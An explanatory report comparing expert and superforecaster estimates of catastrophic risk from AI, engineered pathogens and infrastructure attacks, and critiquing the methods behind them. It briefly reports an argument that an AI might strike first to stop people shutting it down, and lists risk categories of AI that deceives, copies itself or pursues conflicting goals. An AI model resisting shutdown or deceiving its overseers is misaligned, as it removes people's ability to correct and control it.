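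The table gives the median forecasts of the chance, by 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe (for which the tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity). The expert columns show forecasts by AI experts for AI, by biology experts for pathogens, and by experts from all the fields for the last row.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
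|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

AI ranks above engineered pathogens in every column, but the margin varies widely. Superforecasters thought AI was less than three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. Combining natural and engineered pathogens brings their figure for a disease catastrophe to 1.8%, close to their figure for AI. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than AI or disease, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, well below AI.

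The superforecaster columns are the better guide to how the two dangers rank, because largely the same people judged both. The expert columns compare AI experts' estimates for AI with biology experts' estimates for pathogens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so some people seem to find the world more dangerous in general. If more of them study AI than biology, AI will look worse in the expert columns regardless of the actual risks.

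The biology experts' figures are also the weakest in the table. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that 14 people in the tournament counted as biology experts, eight of them graduate students, and that only seven answered the final survey. Their answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological weapon attack, by a state or anyone else, to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, but gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 800 million by 2100. Both could be true if the danger comes mostly after 2050 or from something other than an attack, but it seems at least as likely that people answered the two questions in different frames of mind.

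The organisers also asked how people would divide money and researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra 10,000 dollars and of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. But when the superforecasters were asked to divide 50 billion dollars in an imagined world that spent nothing on these dangers, their answers after the tournament put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they favoured AI for the extra resources because they saw it as underfunded, which is the neglectedness criterion.

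### Why the two groups disagreed about AI

The teams argued mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a workable way to kill so many people. Doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to find them. The more worried forecasters listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and argued that an AI system might strike first to stop people from shutting it down. The point about remote places is a good argument against extinction but a poor one against the loss of a tenth of humanity, which may partly explain why the superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability.

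They also disagreed about infrastructure. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, while others thought people would hand those systems over because AI would run them much more efficiently.

Different views about timing explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

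Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of debate hardly narrowed the difference between the two sides. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a forecast for 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

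The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group, who were all experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

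The institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress, and superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which AI experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Over four such measures of AI progress, experts had given what actually happened an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

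This is a reason to think that the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for an AI catastrophe was too low, though not by how much, because part of their case was that advanced AI might not arrive in time. But fast progress doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, and the experts' better record on AI might come from a habit of expecting all technology to move quickly. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated progress on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

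Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The institute found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so these results give almost no help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

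### The 2026 expert panel

The institute now also runs a panel that answers regular surveys. It introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked them about catastrophic risk in the ninth survey wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

This time the Forecasting Research Institute accounted for the disagreement about AI progress by asking for forecasts under different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as in the tournament, at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For the period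 up to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The institute also calculated how much of each person's estimate of total risk came from AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress, though AI could still be the largest single risk in the slow case.

These shares don't directly show how AI compares with engineered pathogens, because the institute's results group all other causes together. They also have the double-counting problem. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right.

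The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to come by 2035. Superforecasters had been less worried than experts about AI catastrophes in 2022, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller event.

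The death threshold in that definition is by far the easier one to meet. A single train crash can kill fifty people, whereas $100 billion is nearly five times the total losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Infrastructure therefore leads the list for these smaller disasters, though it hardly figures in forecasts of extinction. But these forecasters were often thinking of errors rather than attacks, and the definition excludes attacks made without AI, such as a bombing at a substation or a break-in by hackers.

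### The risk of an AI-assisted epidemic

The most detailed forecasts about engineered pathogens come from a study of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Each estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models passed certain tests by early 2026.

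The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, or to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts gave their 1.5% estimate while picturing an achievement they thought was years away, so they might give a different figure now. They might decide that the danger has arrived early, or that the test is a less reliable sign of danger than it seemed.

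*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* gives some support to the second reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters and experts to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. Most of them expected the AI models to be more useful than they were. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test but overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work.

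*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range with a simple model built from historical cases and expert judgement. If AI made a further 10% of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Because the model also relies partly on expert judgement, its agreement with the survey is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

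Experts in the survey thought safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza with AI help. AI companies would have to keep users from getting around their models' restrictions, and the law would have to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the AI measures also included keeping the most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download one and strip out its protections.

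### How size and date change the order

Much of the disagreement about which threat ranks first is about how often a bad disaster turns into a worse one. Dividing the probability people give the larger disaster by the probability they give the smaller one gives a rough estimate of how often they expect this to happen. It is rough because the ratio of medians from two separate questions can differ from the median of each person's own ratio.

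The median answers in the 2008 Oxford survey imply that an engineered pandemic that killed a million people had about a one in three chance of killing a billion, and that one that killed a billion had a one in five chance of killing everyone. An AI disaster that killed a million had a one in two chance of killing a billion. One that killed a billion was almost certain to kill everyone, because the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same. Respondents rated engineered pandemics more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people, but rated AI more likely to cause extinction.

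The superforecasters in 2022 saw a similar difference. Their figures imply that between one in five and one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, but only one in 80 catastrophes from engineered pathogens. The seven biology experts disagreed. Their figures imply that one in three engineered-pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction, a higher share than the one in four implied by the AI experts' figures for AI. Anyone who thinks AI is far more likely to cause extinction because a disease always leaves survivors is agreeing with the generalist superforecasters over the few biology specialists who answered.

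Forecasters in the tournament already ranked AI first when the threshold was the death of 10% of humanity. The order at 1% is unclear because the tournament didn't ask about AI below the 10% threshold. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and biology experts just over 10%, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

A low threshold for catastrophe can also make AI look far more dangerous than these forecasts do. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy as a catastrophe. The expert panel's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress is much lower, but most of the difference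 could disappear if both groups answered the same question.

How much more likely one threat seems than another can depend on the forecast's end date. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, at 0.5% against 0.01%, but only about twice as likely by 2100. A defence minister planning for the next few years and a foundation planning for the century could use the same forecasts and put different dangers first. Yearly figures can also mislead, because small risks add up over time. A 0.3% yearly risk that stayed constant from 2028 to 2100 would mean about a 20% chance of at least one such epidemic, and a 1.5% yearly risk would mean a chance of about two in three.

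Attacks on water and power have the longest record of real incidents among these threats, but they can't be ranked with the others here because none of these forecasting studies gives them a separate probability. The 2008 survey did not list them, the tournament's main human-made risks were AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the 2026 panel considered infrastructure only as a route by which AI might do harm.

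### What could distort the numbers

Forecasters usually start from base rates, the frequencies of past events. AI catastrophes have no base rate, and the teams in the tournament could not agree on the base rate for natural pandemics, because it depended on how far back they looked and how much they trusted medieval records. They most often settled on a yearly chance of about 0.3% that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, which several teams calculated as 20–24% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was 3.63%, about a sixth of the historical rate, mainly because they expected modern medicine to keep working. That judgement may well be right, but it affects the result more than the historical data do.

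To calculate base rates for biological attacks, the teams had to decide which past events to count. Most counted only attacks that had succeeded on the scale in question, which gave a base rate of zero for nearly every type of attack. The exception was state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they usually counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Some teams went back as far as the siege of Caffa in the fourteenth century.

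Estimates can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Percentages may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, and odds may remind them of lotteries. The examples printed with the question may also have had an effect. One of the institute's staff, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, said the result had surprised the team. He thought experts and superforecasters were less likely to be affected because they were used to such questions, which is plausible but had not been tested when he wrote.

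The institute revised an early report on its expert panel after a reader writing as "titotal" explained an error about a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements. The error shows how easily people can mistake such a prediction for a direct estimate of a risk.

The wording of a question probably distorts the size of the estimates more than their order. If the same people answer questions about AI and pathogens in percentages, any tendency to guess too high should raise both estimates, though not necessarily equally. A ranking within one group therefore deserves more trust than a comparison of one group's 12% with another group's 0.01%.

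A panel's forecasts also depend on who agrees to take part. The organisers recruited some of their experts through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated such risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that people willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are likely to be unusually open to strange ideas. A survey of virologists who had never thought about extinction might give quite different numbers, though not necessarily better ones.

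Superforecasters' separate medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to just under 0.5%, yet they gave 1% for extinction from any cause. Overlap between AI and pathogens can't explain this gap, because it would make the sum larger than the total. The forecasters may have left room for dangers nobody had named. Or people may not hold one consistent set of probabilities, and instead come up with a new estimate for each question.

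### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who run these studies. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were badly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that anyone could act on, because feedback comes too slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that reveal much about the distant future. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the tournament, and in their 2025 paper they still acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

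Checking long-range forecasts against outcomes can take decades. In 1988 and 1997, experts in Philip Tetlock's research forecast changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. *Long range subjective probability* reports that the last outcomes were not known until 2022. Those events were also more familiar than the catastrophes considered here.

When probabilities are very small, even waiting to see what happens may not show whose forecast was better. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. If 2030 passes without one, the experts' penalty will be about 0.000012 and the superforecasters' almost nothing, a difference too small to show who was right.

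A critic can fairly say that a minister who hears figures from 0.12% to 20% learns only that experts disagree, and can pick whichever number suits a decision already made. A figure such as 2.13% is the midpoint of 88 people's opinions, and its two decimal places make it look like a measurement without adding any information.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A minister who spends nothing on a danger has in effect treated its probability as low, and a stated number is easier to challenge than an unstated one. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) argues that putting likelihoods on outcomes, and revising them as information arrives, can help whenever people must act under uncertainty. The article covers a June 2026 conference session where Tetlock and Karger discussed how policymakers use forecasts. Combining forecasts also helps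 somewhat. On the tournament questions with known answers, the median forecasts were clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but they did not beat a simple extension of past trends.

A rough number can also be good enough for some decisions. The AI safety spending that Shulman and Thornley propose would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by about 1 in 65,000. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% comes to about 1 in 6,500 per decade, so the spending would have to remove about a tenth of the risk. On the worried group's 20%, it would have to remove less than a thousandth. The definitions of catastrophe differ, so this comparison is only rough, but it shows that the two sides also need to argue about how well safety research works. Someone who accepts the lower figure can still support the spending if the research works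 fairly well, but even the higher figure doesn't justify it if the research achieves nothing.

The same approach is much less useful for choosing between AI and engineered pathogens. A government with money for only one of them needs to know which risk it can reduce more, and an uncertainty of more than a hundredfold about AI is easily large enough to reverse the answer. The forecasts about DNA screening and restrictions on AI models come closer to what the government needs, because each gives a numerical estimate of a particular measure's effect.

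## Surveys in which experts rate lists of risks

Unlike the forecasting studies, some surveys that ask people to rate a list of risks include infrastructure, alongside AI and several biological dangers. They also take minutes instead of months to complete, so organisers can ask hundreds of people much the same questions every year.

However, these ratings are less informative than forecasts. A forecast that AI has a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 is a claim about a defined event, whereas a severity rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't specify how likely a disaster is or how many people it would kill. The rating is informative mainly when compared with the same person's ratings of other items, so the choice of items can change the result.

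### The World Economic Forum's ranking for 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is based on the best-known survey of this kind. Over 1,300 people from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society answered it in August and September 2025. They chose from a fixed list of 33 global risks, meaning possible events or conditions that would harm a significant proportion of the world's population, economic output or natural resources.

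Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The World Economic Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. In a separate question, respondents each picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. The table shows the items closest to the three threats.

| Item on the list | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years | Picked as most likely crisis of 2026 |
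|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th | 4% |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th | 3% |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | 22nd | 23rd | 2% |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd | 1% |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th | 1% |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 33rd | 25th | Under 1% |

In the two-year ranking, disruptions to infrastructure place above infectious diseases, biological weapons and AI. In the ten-year ranking, AI is far ahead of all of them, having risen more places than any other risk on the list. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw harm from AI as still fairly distant or thought of it as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's 30th place in the two-year ranking understates their short-term worry about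 it.

Infrastructure slips one place between the two periods even though its severity score does not fall, because the scores of other risks rise more. The only one of the 33 risks that respondents expected to become less severe was geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use tariffs, sanctions and other economic tools against one another.

Small differences in rank probably mean very little. The World Economic Forum's chart of average scores covers only the range from about 2.5 to 6. If the 33 risks were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring ranks would be about a tenth of a point apart. Chance could easily explain the gap between 27th and 28th place, but not a rise from 30th to 5th.

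The severity question, which asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, is also ambiguous. It could mean how bad the event would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect after accounting for its probability. The two readings give similar answers for something common, such as inflation, but can give very different answers for a biological weapon, which one respondent might reasonably rate 7 and another 2. Biological weapons may therefore rank low partly because of how respondents read the question.

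AI ranked 8th when people picked the single most likely crisis for 2026, but 30th for severity over two years. The two rankings come from different questions and different ways of counting the answers. The first counts only each person's top choice, so a small, very worried group can lift a risk up the list. About 50 people, or 4%, picked AI. The severity ranking averages everyone's scores, including the low ones. Online harms, by contrast, ranked 12th for severity, but hardly anyone picked them as the most likely crisis.

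### How dividing a threat changes its rank

The list has no item for engineered pathogens. Someone worried about them could give a high score to infectious diseases, to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, or to frontier technologies, if they took that last item to include synthetic biology. But these items also cover other risks. Most infectious diseases are natural, many people probably think mainly of nuclear weapons when they read the weapons item, and frontier technologies include quantum computing.

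When each person can pick only one item, splitting a threat into several entries splits its votes and can lower its rank, even if nobody's opinion changes. In a group of 100 people, 12 might worry most about biology, 10 about AI and 8 about infrastructure. Biology ranks first of the three if each has one entry. If biology has three entries and its 12 supporters split evenly among them, each entry gets 4 votes and ranks below infrastructure.

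Dividing biology among several items also seems to have lowered its rank in the survey's question about 2026. The three items that could cover biology came 22nd, 26th and 30th. Together they received roughly 2% or 3% of the votes, enough for somewhere between 9th and 17th place. That is still less than AI's 4%, and some of those votes were surely about nuclear weapons, so the division does not explain why biology came behind AI on that question.

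Dividing a threat can also lower its average severity score, even though people score every item rather than choosing between them. Suppose one person gives infectious diseases a 6 and biological weapons a 2, and another person does the reverse. Each item averages 4, but a single item covering both should average at least 6, because a category is at least as severe as the worst thing in it. By this logic, a single biological item would have ranked at least as high as its highest-ranked part, and perhaps much higher.

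Respondents do not always rate a broad category of risk at least as high as a specific risk within it. A broad label may bring one typical example to mind. Someone who sees "infectious diseases" might think of ordinary influenza and give the category a low score, then give a higher score to a specific item about laboratory-made viruses.

AI has its own item, but it is a very broad one. The World Economic Forum discusses AI's long-term effects on labour markets and societies as well as its military uses, so a respondent could give AI a 7 because of unemployment without expecting a catastrophe. AI's fifth place is therefore not a ranking of its catastrophic risk. Some of the potential harm from AI also counts under misinformation and disinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten.

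Infrastructure has a similar problem. "Disruptions" can come from storms and worn-out equipment as well as from attacks, and much of the World Economic Forum's chapter on infrastructure covers ageing systems and extreme weather. Yet the Forum attributes the high rank of cyber insecurity partly to more frequent and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. A respondent who feared that hackers would shut down a water plant could have expressed that fear by rating either cyber insecurity (6th) or infrastructure disruptions (22nd) highly.

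The ranking is more useful for following a single risk over time, because the World Economic Forum keeps the basic idea of each risk broadly the same from year to year. Disruptions to critical infrastructure rose four places in the two-year ranking since the previous survey, and two places in the ten-year ranking. The names of risks can still change, however. In 2025 "cyber espionage and warfare" became "cyber insecurity", which people could easily apply to ordinary crime.

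Some lists omit a threat entirely. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. The foundation presents these as today's most threatening catastrophic risks to human life. The report gives each risk a short overview and an article by a specialist, but the foundation did not choose the risks by survey.

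The entry on weapons of mass destruction includes biological weapons. According to that entry, the spread of tools and expertise with both peaceful and military uses makes mistakes and deliberate misuse more likely. Pandemics and infrastructure have no entries. The AI entry is about military decisions, so no entry clearly covers a company losing control of a civilian AI system.

This grouping makes sense for an organisation that wants better international cooperation, since treaties already govern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't rank the risks. Asteroids have a separate entry and engineered pathogens don't, even though Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets over the next century at about 1 in a million, far below his figure for engineered pandemics.

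### The Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe in full the Delphi study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and the spread of everyone's ratings, and could then change their answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

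The study combines a rating survey with a forecast. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

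| AI risk | What it covers | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People deliberately using AI to make or use weapons, including malicious software | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
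| Misalignment | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%). Even after three rounds, experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

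The ranking also changes if it uses average severity instead of the chance of catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, false information scored 3.44, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. But experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. They expected moderate harm from false information, whereas the harm from dangerous capabilities was more likely to be either relatively small or very large.

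Assuming mitigation, the experts gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more. The figure for weapons fell by nine points, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that weapons are easier to deal with than environmental damage. They also kept the description of the mitigation scenario short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

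The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so different groups rated different risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it, so a risk could rank high because its raters were more pessimistic.

Every expert could pick up to three risks of greatest concern from the whole list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so there was some agreement, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not pick even the most common choice. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th for concern but 20th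 for severity.

As in the World Economic Forum's list, biological danger falls under more than one heading. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Each expert can therefore assign a probability to the same disaster twice, which has the opposite effect to dividing votes.

The 24 figures therefore cannot be combined into a total risk from AI. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results this way, since they did not ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 62% chance of a much smaller AI disaster by 2050, a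 deadline twenty years later.

Saeri and colleagues defend their estimates on the grounds that they fall within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, because probabilities of 2% and 20% lead to very different policies. The researchers chose specialists over skilled forecasters, even though specialists usually give higher estimates, because telling 24 technical risks apart requires detailed knowledge.

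### Biology and infrastructure in a survey about AI

The Delphi study ranks AI risks only against one another, so it cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than engineered pathogens or attacks on infrastructure. Its list covers biology as something AI might be used for, and infrastructure as something AI might be used to attack or might damage by accident. It omits pathogens made without AI and attacks carried out without it, such as bombing a substation.

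The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is weak evidence of how experts rate biological risks, because the category runs from malicious software to autonomous weapons and includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert who expected a hugely expensive cyberattack and thought AI-made pathogens impossible could have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. According to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, utilities shared a sector with shops, warehouses and transport. The results therefore contain no separate rating for water or electricity, and the shared score may understate the danger the experts saw to power companies.

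Infrastructure damage was also one of ten kinds of harm used to define each level of severity. For infrastructure, the catastrophic level meant collapse across a continent or the world, with "multiple countries without power" as the example. The blackout that cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for several hours in April 2025 arguably fits that example, though it killed few people and was far less severe than a disaster that kills a million.

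### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

The Delphi study's monetary threshold of 100 billion dollars corresponds to about 8,500 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value for a statistical life, so its threshold of a million deaths is nearly 120 times as high.

A severe engineered pandemic would pass both thresholds, so the low financial threshold gives it no advantage. If researchers compared all three threats on the same scale, attacks on infrastructure would probably rise the most, because they can cost a great deal while killing few people.

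Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars after trying the survey on six experts, because some of the risks already caused more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The level for severe losses still ended at 10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of 50 billion had no level to choose.

The scale also had to cover harms that are hard to quantify. It equated a permanent authoritarian government with a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues say the equivalent might be closer to 100 million. Any scale that compares lost privacy with lost lives would require judgements like these. But the published figures do not show which kind of harm an expert had in mind, so it would be wrong to report the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities as a one-in-five chance that AI will kill a million people.

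### Who answered

The two surveys chose their respondents in almost opposite ways. The World Economic Forum drew on its network of decision-makers and experts, and 1,105 of them scored the severity of at least one risk. They could rate every risk without showing any knowledge of it, so the score for biological weapons probably came mostly from people who had never worked on them. The Forum discarded responses completed in under two minutes, a lenient cutoff for a questionnaire with up to 66 severity scores.

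In these surveys, at least, the same people rated all the threats, as the superforecasters did. But the ranking also depends on who responds. The World Economic Forum reports that respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 10th over the next ten years, while the panel as a whole ranked them 20th.

The Delphi study required its experts to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 45% of the experts who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Around 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Many of the experts are also among the paper's 188 authors, though a much smaller core team designed and analysed the study.

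People could nominate themselves for the Delphi panel, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Experts who think these risks are exaggerated have little reason to spend three rounds rating 24 of them. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

Neither panel was selected for knowledge of disease or power grids. A virologist or a grid engineer could have answered the World Economic Forum's survey, but their scores would have had little effect on an average of over a thousand people. The insurer AXA's survey includes both experts and members of the public, so it can at least show whether specialist knowledge changes the order. Both panels gave their ratings in the second half of 2025, so the ratings do not reflect events in 2026.

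## How governments assess the three threats

Most respondents to the expert surveys rated many dangers outside their own field. The British government, by contrast, assigns each danger to a department, which assesses it on a scale shared by all departments. These assessments form a risk register, which lists possible emergencies and their likelihood and impact ratings.

### How the UK register is made

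The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on July 14, 2026, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

Officials first define a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger, which is the worst version of the event that they find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. The current pandemic scenario has up to half the population falling ill. The choice of scenario matters a great deal because officials score the scenario rather than the danger in general. Power cuts are common, for example, but Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, according to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*.

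Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), a chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. For accidents and natural hazards, departments rely on data and modelling. For attacks, they assess what the attackers want to do, what they are able to do and how vulnerable the target is, then combine these judgements into one percentage.

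The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for attacks, because hostile threats can change faster. A cyberattack and a pandemic with the same likelihood score could therefore differ in annual likelihood by a factor of more than two. If the risk is constant, a 5–25% chance over five years is about 1–6% a year, while the same chance over two years is about 2.5–13% a year.

Impact also runs from 1 to 5. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage, and the loss of essential services such as water, energy and health care. They base the score on the most severe consequences. A blackout that kills few people can therefore score 5 because it disrupts everything that needs electricity. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the assessments before officials plot each risk on a matrix.

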